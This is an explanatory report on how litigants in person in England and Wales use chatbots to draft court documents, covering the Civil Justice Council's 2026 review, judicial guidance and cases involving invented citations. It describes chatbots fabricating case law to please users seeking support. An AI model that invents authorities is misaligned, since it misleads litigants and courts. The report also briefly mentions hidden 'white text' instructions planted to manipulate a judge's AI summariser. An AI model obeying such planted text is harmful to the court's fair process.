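# Litigants in person and AI in the Civil Justice Council's 2026 report on court documents

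## People without lawyers in the civil courts, and the documents they must write

A litigant in person is a party to a court case who has no lawyer. Courts in other countries use the term "self-represented" or, in the United States, "pro se". Any individual in England and Wales may bring or defend a civil claim this way. Civil claims are disputes between people, businesses or public bodies, over anything from a parking charge to the ownership of a house. Criminal prosecutions follow separate rules. Litigants in person must also write their own court documents, which solicitors and barristers train for years to do.

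Chatbots such as ChatGPT can now produce those documents in seconds at little or no cost. Some of the drafts cite court judgments that do not exist. In 2025 the Civil Justice Council, the statutory body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, set up a working group to consider whether court documents prepared with AI need new rules. The group's remit covered lawyers and expert witnesses, but *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) counts litigants in person among the subjects of the recommendations that the Council published on 29 October 2026.

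### How many people do this, and why

Defendants do not contest most claims in the County Court, which handles the bulk of civil cases. The Ministry of Justice, in *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026), counted 1,938,000 claims in 2025, and defendants contested 279,000 in the same year. According to the Ministry's guide to the figures, a defendant has 14 days to reply to a claim and can pay, admit the claim and ask for time to pay, dispute it or do nothing. Doing nothing usually leads to a default judgment, which the court gives without hearing the defendant's side. Default judgments made up 93% of all judgments in 2025.

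The Ministry's figures on legal representation cover defended claims. Between October and December 2025, both sides had a lawyer in 39% of these claims, only the claimant had one in 41%, only the defendant in 3%, and neither side in about 17%. Roughly six defended claims in ten, or about 40,000 in three months, therefore had a litigant in person on at least one side. About 58% of defendants had no lawyer, compared with 20% of claimants.

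Both sides had lawyers in 87% of defended damages claims but in only 25% of defended money claims. A likely reason is that insurers pay for many of the lawyers in injury cases, whereas in money claims a company is often pursuing an individual for a modest sum. Of the 388,000 money claims that reached the County Court in that quarter, 191,000 were for less than £500. Few people would pay a solicitor to argue over such a small sum, especially as the winner of a small claim cannot normally recover legal fees from the loser.

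The number of claims has since grown. Legal Futures, in *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026), reported 571,250 new claims for April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the series began in 2009. The Ministry thought claims over parking on private land had probably caused much of the rise. Defendants contested 82,000 claims in those months, 15% more than a year earlier (Law Gazette, 2026). If parties lacked lawyers at the same rate as in late 2025, about 50,000 of those claims involved a litigant in person. None of these figures measures chatbot use.

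Lack of money is the most common reason people go without a lawyer, according to 2011 Ministry research summarised in *Litigants in person*, by the family lawyers' association Resolution. Some people thought, rightly or not, that their case was simple enough to handle alone, and others doubted that a lawyer was the best person to advance their interests.

Parliament then cut back legal aid, the public funding that pays for lawyers. The Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 removed it from most private family disputes from April 2013, as the Ministry of Justice notes in *Civil representation* (2026), and from much of the law on debt, housing, employment and welfare benefits. Applications for civil representation under the narrower scheme have stayed between 113,000 and 122,000 a year since 2016. These figures exclude people who don't apply because they no longer qualify.

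The cuts probably matter most in the family courts. Today's Family Lawyer (2026) reported that neither side had a lawyer in nearly half of the private family cases that ended between January and March 2026, and that both sides had one in only 13%. But those courts have their own rules, and the Council's remit is civil justice. The 2012 Act probably explains less about why the typical County Court defendant has no lawyer, since legal aid was unlikely to pay for one in a £400 parking dispute even before the Act.

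### What the documents are for

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid £6,000 bill for an extension, and neither has a lawyer. The builder starts with a claim form and particulars of claim, which set out what the two agreed, what went wrong and what he wants. The homeowner answers with a defence. Lawyers call these documents statements of case, or pleadings. They define the dispute, and a judge will not normally decide a point that neither side has raised in them.

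Before the hearing, each side sends in witness statements. The builder's assistant might describe the day the roof leaked, as a witness of fact, someone who gives evidence of what they saw, heard or did. A surveyor who gives an opinion on why the roof leaked is an expert and writes an expert report. Either party may also file a skeleton argument, a written outline of its legal argument, with the legislation and earlier cases that support it.

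The Civil Justice Council's interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, uses the same four groups of documents and includes chronologies and lists of issues with skeleton arguments. Who is responsible for a document depends on its type, and the absence of a lawyer changes this more for some types than for others.

| Document | Who answers for it if the party has a lawyer | Who answers for it if the party has none | Statement of truth |
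|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of case | Usually the lawyer who signs it, sometimes with the client | The litigant | Yes |
| Witness statement | The witness, though a solicitor usually prepares it and owes duties over it | The witness | Yes |
| Expert report | The expert | The expert | Yes |
| Skeleton argument | The lawyer who puts their name to it | The litigant | No |

A statement of truth is a signed confirmation that the facts in a document are believed to be true. The Civil Procedure Rules, the rulebook of the civil courts, require one on each of the documents marked "yes" above. Someone who signs without honestly believing those facts risks proceedings for contempt of court, for which a judge can send them to prison.

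A statement of truth confirms facts, so it does little to protect a court from inaccurate statements of law. Skeleton arguments are the documents most likely to contain many case citations, and they carry no statement of truth. When a lawyer has written one, the court relies on the lawyer's professional duties instead.

Many litigants in person will never write a skeleton argument. Small claims, generally those worth up to £10,000, accounted for 9,600 of the 13,000 trials in the last quarter of 2025, and the Ministry of Justice describes their hearings as accessible to people without lawyers. Other court documents can still contain legal argument. The Council noted that many statements of case should not contain legal submissions, but that in numerous circumstances they can and should. The homeowner's defence might therefore cite a case on defective building work that may well have come from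 a chatbot.

### What a litigant in person owes the court

In its interim report, the Council restated that a litigant in person must not knowingly mislead the court. It added that even the most scrupulous person without a lawyer can put forward material that is legally wrong. Judges allow for this and do not rely on such a person's legal submissions as they would on a lawyer's.

The word "knowingly" matters when litigants use chatbots. Suppose a homeowner copies a case invented by a chatbot into her defence without checking it, believing it to be real. She has not knowingly misled anyone or signed her statement of truth dishonestly, so she has breached neither duty.

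Courts are less forgiving of honest mistakes in procedure. The leading authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Barton v Wright Hassall LLP* (2018). Mr Barton was representing himself in a professional negligence claim against his former solicitors, Wright Hassall. He had until 25 June 2013 to serve the claim form (formally deliver it to the other side). On 24 June he emailed it to the solicitors acting for Wright Hassall. Under the practice direction on service, which supplements the court rules and explains how to follow them, service by email is valid only if the recipient has already agreed in writing to accept it. These solicitors had not agreed, and they told him so on 4 July, after the claim form had expired. The appeal went ahead on the assumption that a new claim would be out of time.

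Mr Barton asked the court to treat his email as valid service anyway, and three of the five justices refused. Lord Sumption, for the majority, accepted that the lack of a lawyer will often justify allowances in managing a case and conducting a hearing. But he said it will not usually justify "a lower standard of compliance with rules or orders of the court", a passage that the law firm Rosling King quotes in *Barton v Wright Hassall LLP [2018] UKSC 12* (2018). Mr Barton was also an experienced litigant who knew that some solicitors did not accept service by email.

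Lord Sumption said that litigants in person should learn the rules for any step they are about to take, unless the rules are "particularly inaccessible or obscure" (quoted in *Litigants in person must get familiar with rules, practice directions*, Local Government Lawyer). *No Special Favours*, a commentary in the Financial Remedies Journal, points out that it is hard to say which rules would qualify. The rule on which Mr Barton lost was in a supplementary text that few people outside the law have ever opened. The commentary also quotes a 2023 High Court ruling, *Mainline Pipelines Limited v Phillips*, in which Judge Paul Matthews said that the country has no special set of rules for litigants in person.

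The allowances that Lord Sumption had in mind are partly based on the rules themselves. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment No. 4) Rules 2015* (2015) introduced rule 3.1A, which applies whenever at least one party has no lawyer. Under the current text published by the Ministry of Justice, the court must "have regard to" that fact when it uses its case management powers. At a hearing, it must also adopt the procedure it thinks will best serve the rules' overriding objective, which is to deal with cases justly and at proportionate cost. If witnesses are giving evidence, the judge may ask the unrepresented party what a witness can speak about or ought to be cross-examined on, and may then put suitable questions to the witness.

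All of this concerns how a judge runs the case. Rule 3.1A does not exempt defective documents, and under rule 3.4 the court can strike out any party's statement of case if it discloses no reasonable grounds, abuses the court's process or breaks a rule. *A Handbook*, by the Judiciary of England and Wales, explains that judges must give litigants in person due assistance but cannot give them legal advice or appear to favour them. The homeowner therefore has to ask someone else if she wants to know whether her defence is sound in law.

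Unlike litigants in person, solicitors answer to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and barristers to the Bar Standards Board. Both must act with honesty and integrity, avoid misleading the court and advance only arguments that are properly arguable. The Council considers that a lawyer who relies on a fictitious case breaches these duties. The consequences range from a public rebuke to referral to the police.

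Lawyers who use AI for much of their drafting are also regulated. Garfield Law, which the Council mentions, uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim. The Solicitors Regulation Authority required the firm to designate regulated solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards. If the builder in the example above gets his particulars from Garfield, a solicitor is accountable for them, but if he gets much the same text from a general chatbot, he is responsible for it himself and may be unable to tell whether it is right.

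### How a chatbot comes to cite a case that does not exist

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. Developers also train the model on ratings of its answers, which makes its drafts more useful and polite. When someone asks for a defence to a building claim, the model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come first. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the draft is complete, without having to consult a law report.

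This works well for the parts of a court document that follow a pattern, such as the headings, the numbered paragraphs and the formal phrases. But a case citation also follows a pattern, with two names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. After training on many thousands of citations, a model can produce one that looks right in every element but refers to no real case. This seldom happens with a famous case, because the correct details appear often in the training text. An obscure ruling, such as one about a leaking extension, may appear once or not at all, and the most plausible continuation is then a mixture of other cases.

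Such output is usually called hallucination, meaning false material that an AI system presents as real. The Council's examples are citations, references to legislation or articles, and passages of text. The way people phrase their questions probably makes it more common. A litigant tends to ask for a case that supports her side, and a model whose training rewarded helpful answers is liable to supply one even when none exists.

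Errors about real cases are harder to catch. The citation is correct, but the draft attributes to the judges something that only the losing side argued, or includes a quotation that doesn't appear in the judgment. A draft can also mislead by omission. It might accurately cite *Barton* as authority that courts make allowances for litigants in person, but omit that Mr Barton lost. The Council also worried that errors and biases that models pick up from their training data might be harder to identify than hallucinations.

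Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and specialist legal products draw on databases of judgments. A model that has the text of a real judgment is less likely to invent one entirely, though it can still summarise the real one wrongly. Litigants in person can check for free that a recent case exists, since the National Archives and the charity BAILII publish judgments online, but they usually lack the skill to read a judgment and work out whether it supports their argument.

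### Who can change the rules

The Council can only advise. Its statutory functions, as listed on the web page for its AI project, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, include keeping the civil justice system under review and considering how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient. Its working group, led by the appeal judge Sir Colin Birss, had to consult and then report.

The Civil Procedure Rule Committee makes the rules, such as rule 3.1A. The senior judiciary makes practice directions with a minister's approval, usually after the committee has considered them. *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (Local Government Lawyer, 2026) reports that the Council asked for a new practice direction on AI, which the senior judiciary, not the Council, would have to make.

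The Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board write and enforce the codes of conduct for their professions. The Council took the view in its interim report that guidance for lawyers on AI should come from the professional bodies. Neither regulator has any authority over a homeowner defending her own case. A binding duty on her to check or disclose what a chatbot wrote would have to come from an Act of Parliament, a court rule, a practice direction or a judge's order.

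## The first false citations and the first judicial guidance, 2023 to 2025

No such duty existed when invented cases began to reach the courts, so judges used their existing powers to deal with them. The problem first drew wide attention in the United States. In June 2023, in *Mata v Avianca*, a New York judge penalised two lawyers and their firm for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The best-known early case in England came six months later and involved a taxpayer with no lawyer.

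### Nine tax decisions that never happened

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, penalised Mrs Harber for not telling it that she owed capital gains tax after disposing of a property. She appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax disputes under its own rules rather than the Civil Procedure Rules, and filed the names, dates and summaries of nine earlier tribunal decisions that supported her. The High Court later described her case in an appendix to *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which concerned lawyers.

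The tribunal searched its own website and other legal sites and found none of the nine. Mrs Harber said that a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them. When the tribunal asked whether ChatGPT or something similar had produced them, she said this was "possible", but that she couldn't see that it mattered, because there must be real decisions to the same effect. She then asked how the tribunal could be confident that HMRC's cases were genuine. The tribunal answered that HMRC had provided every judgment in full. It added that anyone could look them up on free websites such as BAILII, though Mrs Harber had not known that these sites existed.

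The tribunal accepted that she had not known the decisions were false. It dismissed her appeal on its merits and did not penalise her for the citations. Her question about HMRC's cases was reasonable, since someone who doesn't know where to check can't tell a real citation from an invented one.

Also in December 2023, the senior judiciary issued its first guidance to judges on AI. Legal Futures reported in *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told* that, under the guidance, it was "appropriate" for judges to ask unrepresented people whether they had used AI and what checks they had made. Lawyers who used AI responsibly normally did not need to mention it, although a judge might need to remind some of them to verify their citations. From the start, judges had more encouragement to question litigants in person about AI than to question lawyers, who already had a professional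 duty to be accurate.

### An invented case for a correct argument

The next litigants, Birgitte and Karsten Olsen, came closer to serious trouble. They were a couple in their sixties living on universal credit, and they owed just over €5.8 million under a Danish court judgment. The creditor had registered the judgment in London to enforce it there, and the Olsens appealed without a lawyer. Their papers included a two-page summary of a Court of Appeal case called *Flynn v Breitenbach*, which supported their main point that nobody can enforce a foreign judgment in England once the time limit for enforcing it in its home country has passed.

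Mr Justice Kerr described the rest of the episode in the High Court's judgment in *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S*. He asked the couple to look into the cited case over lunch on the first day of the hearing. They came back and assured him it was on BAILII, but it wasn't. Overnight they wrote that the summary had come from their "extensive legal network", which had taken it from internal databases. By the second day the judge had confirmed that the case did not exist, and they reluctantly accepted this and apologised.

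Nobody established that AI had produced the summary. Kerr J thought its style suggested a lawyer who knew the relevant law but whose first language was not English. The High Court nonetheless included *Olsen* in *Ayinde* as an example of the harm done by AI tools. Kerr J accepted the Olsens' argument based on real cases, so they didn't need the invented one.

He then had to consider whether to summon them for contempt of court. He decided against it "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly", because he doubted that any judge could be sure, to the criminal standard of proof, that they knew the summary was a fake. A court also could not compel them to say who had supplied it. He also took account of their age, their otherwise proper conduct and the public cost of the legal aid they would be entitled to.

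The winner of a civil appeal can usually expect the loser to pay its costs, and a litigant in person can claim for time spent on the case. In the High Court's *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S (Consequential Matters)* (2025), Kerr J found that the Olsens had in substance won but awarded them nothing for the appeal, partly because their documents were long and repetitive and partly because they had cited the invented case. He called this "bad misconduct", even assuming they had believed the case was real. It had prolonged the hearing, and the judge had to investigate the case himself.

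### What *Ayinde* requires of lawyers

On 6 June 2025 Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson gave a single judgment on two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court. They used the Hamid jurisdiction, the court's power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties that lawyers owe it.

In the first case, Frederick Ayinde wanted temporary housing from Haringey council. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that do not exist. One of them carried the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for an explanation. Ms Forey drafted the reply, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She denied having used AI. The judges thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. They held that this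 met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and another company for £89.4 million. He had gathered legal authorities using public AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor relied on them without checking. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and one invented decision bore the name of the judge dealing with the application. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator. It accepted that Mr Al-Haroun had not meant to mislead anyone and took no action against him, since it was concerned with the conduct of lawyers. If he had been representing himself, he could have made the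 same mistake, and nobody on his side would have had a professional duty to check the citations.

According to the judgment, anyone who uses AI for legal research in professional work must check the results against an authoritative source before relying on them. Suitable sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer who relies on someone else's research has the same duty.

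The High Court also considered a tax tribunal's advice to people without lawyers. In *Zzaman v HMRC*, decided earlier in 2025, a taxpayer had used AI to help write his arguments. Most of the cases he cited were real, but none supported his points. The tribunal suggested several ways to reduce the risk, such as asking the tool to cite specific paragraphs and telling it not to answer if unsure. The court doubted that telling the tool not to answer would make much difference and said that the critical safeguard was to check an authoritative source, which for Mr Zzaman would have meant finding the cases and reading them.

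### Which sanctions can reach a litigant in person

If a lawyer fails in these duties, the court can choose from the seven responses in the table below. The choice depends on factors such as how the false material came to be filed, whether the lawyer explained it promptly and truthfully, and how much time and money everyone else spent dealing with it. A judge can consider the same factors for a litigant in person and use most of the same powers.

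| Response listed in *Ayinde* | Available against a litigant in person? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonition | Yes | No professional reputation at stake |
| Costs order | Yes | In small claims, generally only for unreasonable behaviour |
| Wasted costs order | No | Applies only to those who represent someone else |
| Striking out the case | Yes | Needs an abuse of process or another ground in the rules |
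| Referral to a regulator | No | Possible if the litigant happens to be a lawyer |
| Contempt proceedings | Yes | Requires proof of dishonesty to the criminal standard |
| Referral to the police | Yes | Requires a deliberate attempt to interfere with justice |

The courts responded to the lawyers in *Ayinde* with wasted costs orders and referral to a regulator, but neither can be used against a litigant in person such as a homeowner defending a building claim. A wasted costs order makes a representative pay costs caused by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct, so carelessness is enough. Referral to a regulator can end a career. The exception is a lawyer acting for herself, who still has a regulator. Legal Futures' *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton* describes a barrister who reported herself to her regulator, although the judge in her family case had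 treated her as a litigant in person.

The most serious sanctions require a guilty state of mind. Contempt carries up to two years in prison, and perverting the course of justice up to life. For contempt, the person must have known that the material was false or have had no honest belief that it was true, and negligence is not enough. This protects most people who trust a chatbot, but it probably protects them less once a judge has warned them about invented cases, because they will find it harder to claim they honestly believed the next unchecked draft.

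Striking out does not depend on dishonesty in the same way, though courts use it sparingly. A week before the *Ayinde* hearing, in *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, Mr Justice Fordham struck out the grounds of appeal of a former solicitor who was appealing against being struck off. Mr Bandla had cited 25 non-existent cases, admitted that he had not checked them, and kept them in his documents after the regulator pointed out the problem. Someone with no legal training who withdrew a false citation at once would have a much stronger argument against having the rest of their case struck out.

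That leaves criticism and costs as the usual responses to an honest mistake. The High Court said that criticism alone would rarely be sufficient for a lawyer. It often has to be sufficient for a litigant in person, who may be too poor to pay a costs order and, if they lose, has no costs award to forfeit.

### Three more cases in 2025

Marc Gunnarsson received only a warning for citing invented cases. HMRC wanted to recover £12,918 in coronavirus support payments from him, and its appeal reached the Upper Tribunal, one level above the First-tier Tribunal, in May 2025. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*, he used AI to help write his skeleton argument and filed it the day before the hearing. HMRC found that three of the tribunal decisions cited in it were invented, and Judge Rupert Jones warned against relying on AI without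 checking. The Upper Tribunal's *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025) shows that he lost because the payments were for self-employed people and he was a director or employee of a company, not because of the false citations.

The High Court responded much more harshly in *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Limited* (2025), decided on 3 December. Wemimo Taiwo had claimed about £2 million over her treatment by a letting company, and a judge had dismissed it for fundamental dishonesty. She wanted to appeal and had no lawyer in court. Emmanuel Diamond, who had been her litigation friend (a person who conducts a case for someone who lacks the capacity to do so), helped her. Mr Justice Constable asked for a copy of one of the authorities in her written argument. He did not receive one, and concluded that the authority was bogus and "no doubt falsely created by AI". Another document cited a Court of Appeal ruling in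 a real dispute that had never gone beyond the County Court. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, could produce the same false reference.

Mr Diamond told the court that he had stepped back from the case when the first of these documents was written, and that various people had helped Ms Taiwo with it. Constable J rejected this as "wholly untrue". He said false citations were just as unsatisfactory from a litigant in person as from a lawyer, though the sanction might differ. He also warned that lawyers who help with such documents behind the scenes could be referred for misconduct.

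The judge ordered Ms Taiwo to pay 75% of the company's costs from the previous spring, including £7,500 on account. He also made a civil restraint order, which stopped her and Mr Diamond from making further applications in the case without the court's permission. Neither order indicates the usual penalty for citing a fake case, because the restraint order rested on applications that were totally without merit, and the costs order reflected hopeless grounds of appeal and repeatedly rewritten documents as well as the fake case.

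Six days later the Court of Appeal dealt far more gently with a mother in a family case, *D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025). She had asked a district judge to step aside for bias and had enclosed 60 pages of argument. Some of the cases she cited did not exist, and others did not support her points. The father's barrister pointed this out at the appeal hearing in October 2025, nine months after she had sent the document, and she accepted that she had used AI. Lord Justice Baker cleared her of any intention to mislead. He called it "entirely understandable" that people in her position turn to AI for help, and the court imposed no sanction for the citations.

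But he also said that all parties, with or without lawyers, must make sure that the cases they cite are "genuine and provide authority for the proposition advanced". This goes further than the familiar duty not to mislead the court knowingly. On this view, the homeowner who copies an invented case into her defence in good faith has still breached a duty to the court.

The remark's weight is uncertain. Baker LJ made it after deciding the appeals, so later courts could treat it as not strictly binding, although the other two judges agreed with his judgment. Two months later the Civil Justice Council described only the narrower form of unrepresented litigants' duty. The wider form also requires them to judge whether a real case supports their argument, which few can do without training.

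### How the guidance to judges changed

The judiciary revised its 2023 guidance twice in 2025, in April and October. Lord Justice Birss, who chairs the Council's working group, had backed the first version and, as lead judge for AI, welcomed the latest. The current text is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Its cover is dated 8 October, but UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) gives 31 October, presumably the publication date. The Council's interim report of February 2026 still treated it as the most recent version, and the judiciary does not appear to have replaced it since.

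The passage on people without lawyers starts from the position that a chatbot may be the only advice some of them get. They rarely have the skills to verify what it produces and may not know that it is prone to error. If a judge thinks that a litigant has used one to prepare a document, it is appropriate to take three steps:

- ask whether this is so
- ask what checks, if any, the litigant has made
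- tell the litigant that they are responsible for what they put to the court.

The third step seems to have been new in April 2025, since Legal Futures' report on the original guidance mentioned only the two questions. The passage did not change between April and October, even though the High Court decided *Ayinde* in between.

The October version did change other parts of the guidance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a notice announcing that version, highlights its fuller treatment of hallucinations and biased training data. The new guidance also covers "white text", which is text hidden in a document that a computer can read but a person can't. A party could use it to plant instructions for an AI system that a judge might use to summarise the papers.

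Both 2025 versions list signs that AI may have written a document, including unfamiliar cases, American citations or spelling, and polished arguments that turn out to contain obvious errors. The October version adds a leftover prompt, or a stock refusal that begins "as an AI language model". These signs can justify asking whether AI was used, but they are weak evidence that it was. American spelling helped raise suspicion in *Ayinde*, where the barrister had written "emphasized" in her grounds but spelled the word with an "s" in her letters. However, some British publishers also use the "z", and a litigant can delete a leftover prompt in seconds. Invented cases are a better sign, but someone has to try to look them up to discover that they don't exist.

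### What depends on the individual judge

Dealing with each case separately has advantages. A judge can distinguish Mr Diamond, who gave an untrue explanation, from a mother who admitted what she had done. People with no other source of help can keep using chatbots without filling in another form or breaking a rule they have never heard of. The courts also needed no new powers for this.

The approach works only if someone notices the false citations. The tribunal searched for Mrs Harber's cases itself, and judges questioned the authorities in *Olsen* and *Taiwo*. HMRC caught Mr Gunnarsson's false citations, and the father's barrister exposed the mother's. Where neither side has a lawyer, only the judge is likely to notice, but a claimant can usually get a default judgment without any judge reading the legal argument.

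The published cases cannot show how common false citations were, because they come mainly from the higher courts and the tax tribunals, and most County Court judgments never appear online. A district judge who disregards a doubtful citation in a short small claims hearing may leave no public record of it.

Judges have wide discretion even after they spot a problem. The guidance makes it "appropriate" but not compulsory to ask about AI, and gives no advice on what to do if a litigant has made no checks. A judge could ignore the citation, allow time to correct the document, refuse costs or consider striking it out. The Olsens lost their costs for citing one false case that the judge assumed they had thought was real, while the mother in *D* lost nothing for citing several. The Olsens' repetitive documents and the family courts' general reluctance to award costs in disputes about children partly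 explain the difference. Even so, nobody could have predicted from these rulings what the penalty for one honest mistake would be.

The guidance is also written for judges and their staff. It is online, but a homeowner drafting a defence has no particular reason to look for it. She may not learn that she is responsible for a chatbot's citations until a judge suspects they are false, and by then the other side may have paid a lawyer to search for cases that don't exist.

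## Left out of the inquiry, then raised by those consulted, January 2025 to July 2026

In January 2025, five months before the High Court decided *Ayinde*, the Civil Justice Council agreed at its annual strategy meeting to set up a working group on how legal representatives, such as solicitors and barristers, use AI to prepare court documents. The best-known English example of false citations at that point was still the tax appeal of Mrs Harber, who had no lawyer.

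### A question about lawyers only

Under terms of reference approved by the Council's Executive Committee, the group had to decide whether the courts needed rules on lawyers' use of AI to prepare documents, including pleadings, witness statements and expert reports. The Council's project page gave no reason for limiting the question to lawyers. The interim report of 17 February 2026 partly explains this by describing lawyers as "a specific context" because they are already subject to professional regulation. A working group can compare lawyers' existing duties with the new risks to find any gaps. It would have had far less to compare for litigants in person, who owe the court little beyond not knowingly misleading it.

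According to TheNigeriaLawyer's *UK Civil Justice Council establishes AI working group* (2025), Sir Colin Birss hinted at the project at London International Disputes Week, where he said the judiciary must lead the way in using AI responsibly to make the courts more efficient.

The project page lists eight members, with Birss as chair and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, as his deputy. John Cuss and Dr John Sorabji were the Council's solicitor and barrister members, and Lisa McClory and Shobana Iyer represented the Law Society and the Bar Council, the professional bodies for solicitors and barristers. Dan Hoadley was the Council's member for digital technology, though the interim report does not list him. Professor Sue Prince was the Council's lay representative. No member represented an advice charity or people who conduct their own cases. That membership suited a question about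 lawyers, but it would have been a weak basis for deciding what people without lawyers can reasonably do to check a chatbot's work.

The group had its terms changed once, when the Civil Justice Council agreed to its request to cover experts' own use of AI in preparing their reports as well as lawyers' use of it. The Council's interim report records no similar request for litigants in person. It lists them among the subjects it does not cover, together with judges' use of AI, tools that only check spelling or formatting, and the deliberate use of AI to put false evidence before a court.

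Experts were probably easier to add. They already owe duties to the court under the Civil Procedure Rules, many have professional regulators, and they sign a special statement of truth to which the rule committee could add a sentence. The group had no equally simple change to propose for litigants in person.

The group still devoted three paragraphs to litigants in person, and these were the Council's fullest published reasoning on the subject until the final report.

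### Documents that no professional answers for

Most of the group's proposals for lawyers relied on a named lawyer taking professional responsibility for a document. If a statement of case or skeleton argument had one, the group saw no need for any further rule about AI. A barrister who cites an invented case can lose her career whichever program produced it, so the court gains little by knowing which one she used.

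Some of those who responded to the interim report doubted that professional responsibility was enough even for lawyers. The Bar Council accepted the proposal for pleadings and skeleton arguments, but warned that the courts could not be sure lawyers understood AI. It wanted at least some rules, practice directions or guidance. The Association of Costs Lawyers, which represents specialists in disputes over legal fees, said a similar safeguard had failed. In *All court documents should include declaration on use of AI* (2026), it described "numerous cases" of solicitors signing inaccurate bills that unregulated people had drafted.

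If the homeowner from the earlier example writes her own defence to the builder's claim, it carries only her name. No professional is responsible for it, so the group's condition is not met. By the group's logic, that is a reason to consider some other safeguard, but the group said only that AI use by litigants in person "requires a different focus".

It also thought that regulating them would be particularly difficult, partly because no regulatory framework governs their conduct. That is true of professional regulation, but the Civil Procedure Rules apply to the homeowner just as they applied to Mr Barton. The group noted that Practice Direction 57AC, which sets detailed requirements for trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, applies whether or not a party has a lawyer. So a practice direction could impose an AI requirement on everyone. The harder problems would be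 making sure that people without lawyers had heard of it, and choosing a fair penalty for those who broke it by mistake.

### Errors older than chatbots

The group pointed out that people without lawyers filed incorrect and misleading documents long before they had AI, and that judges already treat their legal submissions with caution.

This is a good argument against treating every AI-assisted error as a new kind of misconduct. A litigant who misunderstands a limitation period because a chatbot explained it badly is in much the same position as one who misread a library book. In both cases the judge must apply the correct law and already knows how to deal with a party who gets it wrong.

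The argument is weaker for invented cases. Before chatbots, a litigant who filed a detailed summary of a case that didn't exist had almost certainly made it up or got it from someone who had. Now she can file one in good faith, so a judge can infer much less about her honesty from the document. Kerr J faced a version of this problem in *Olsen*, where he could not be sure whether the couple knew that their summary was false.

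The judge's caution also does little to protect the other party. Suppose the builder's particulars of claim cite three convincing but invented cases on when a customer must pay for defective work. A judge who reads them may give them little weight. The homeowner, who has no lawyer either, may believe them and pay £6,000 that she doesn't owe, in which case no judge will see the document. If she had a solicitor, she would pay for the time it took to find out that the cases were invented.

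AI may also have increased the number of people who represent themselves. The law firm Kennedys, in *The AI-assisted litigant in person*, argues that free tools seem to be encouraging this, and describes an influx of pleadings that look professional but can be inaccurate, incoherent and procedurally flawed. Kennedys writes from the point of view of defendants, who have to answer these documents, and reports its impression without counting cases. Birss, who chaired the working group, raised a similar concern in October 2026, when he suggested a strict page limit to help judges who were struggling with AI-drafted claims (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*).

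If they are right, the individual errors may be old, but there are now more of them and they look different. Judges could tolerate an occasional muddled handwritten defence without any special procedure, but a steady flow of long, polished ones takes up far more of their time, even if each contains no more mistakes than before.

### The risk of putting people off

The group was cautious mainly because of access to justice. AI could help people who can't afford a lawyer, so the group considered it undesirable as a matter of policy to discourage them from using it. The group also thought they would use AI anyway, many of them without understanding the risks and without meaning to mislead anyone.

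Some judges' experience supports this. In June 2026 the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told peers that many judges found AI-assisted submissions from litigants in person "more helpful, easier to digest" than unaided ones, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). A clearer document may well help a judge understand what a litigant wants.

A well-written document doesn't necessarily get the litigant a better result. A defence can read well and still leave out the one fact that would have won the case, and a litigant who trusts a chatbot's view of her prospects may turn down a sensible settlement. Jones (2026) reported in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that a review of AI in the justice system found people were measuring its effect on efficiency but not whether it helped anyone deal with a legal problem.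 The group was careful to write of AI's "potential" to assist, and nobody has yet shown how much it helps litigants in person.

The group's access-to-justice argument is a strong reason to reject a ban on chatbots, but a much weaker reason to leave litigants without guidance. A ban would take away the only help some people have, and the threat of costs for every mistake might deter them almost as effectively. But a page of plain advice on how to look up a case on BAILII would discourage hardly anyone, and might make the chatbot more useful to them. The group did not distinguish between these measures when it described "any regulation" of litigants' AI use as difficult.

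### A declaration that might alert the court

The group discussed only one specific measure, an AI declaration on documents from litigants in person. It thought this might at least alert the court that the material could be inaccurate or fictitious, but added that litigants might ignore the requirement. It said it had reached no final view.

Some litigants in person would certainly ignore a requirement to make a declaration about AI use. Many people in the County Court miss deadlines and fill in forms incorrectly, and someone who has never read a practice direction won't know that it requires a declaration. Others might not realise that they had used AI at all. A false reference in *Taiwo* matched what Google's AI Overview could produce, and a person who copied it from the top of the search results might honestly say that she had only used Google.

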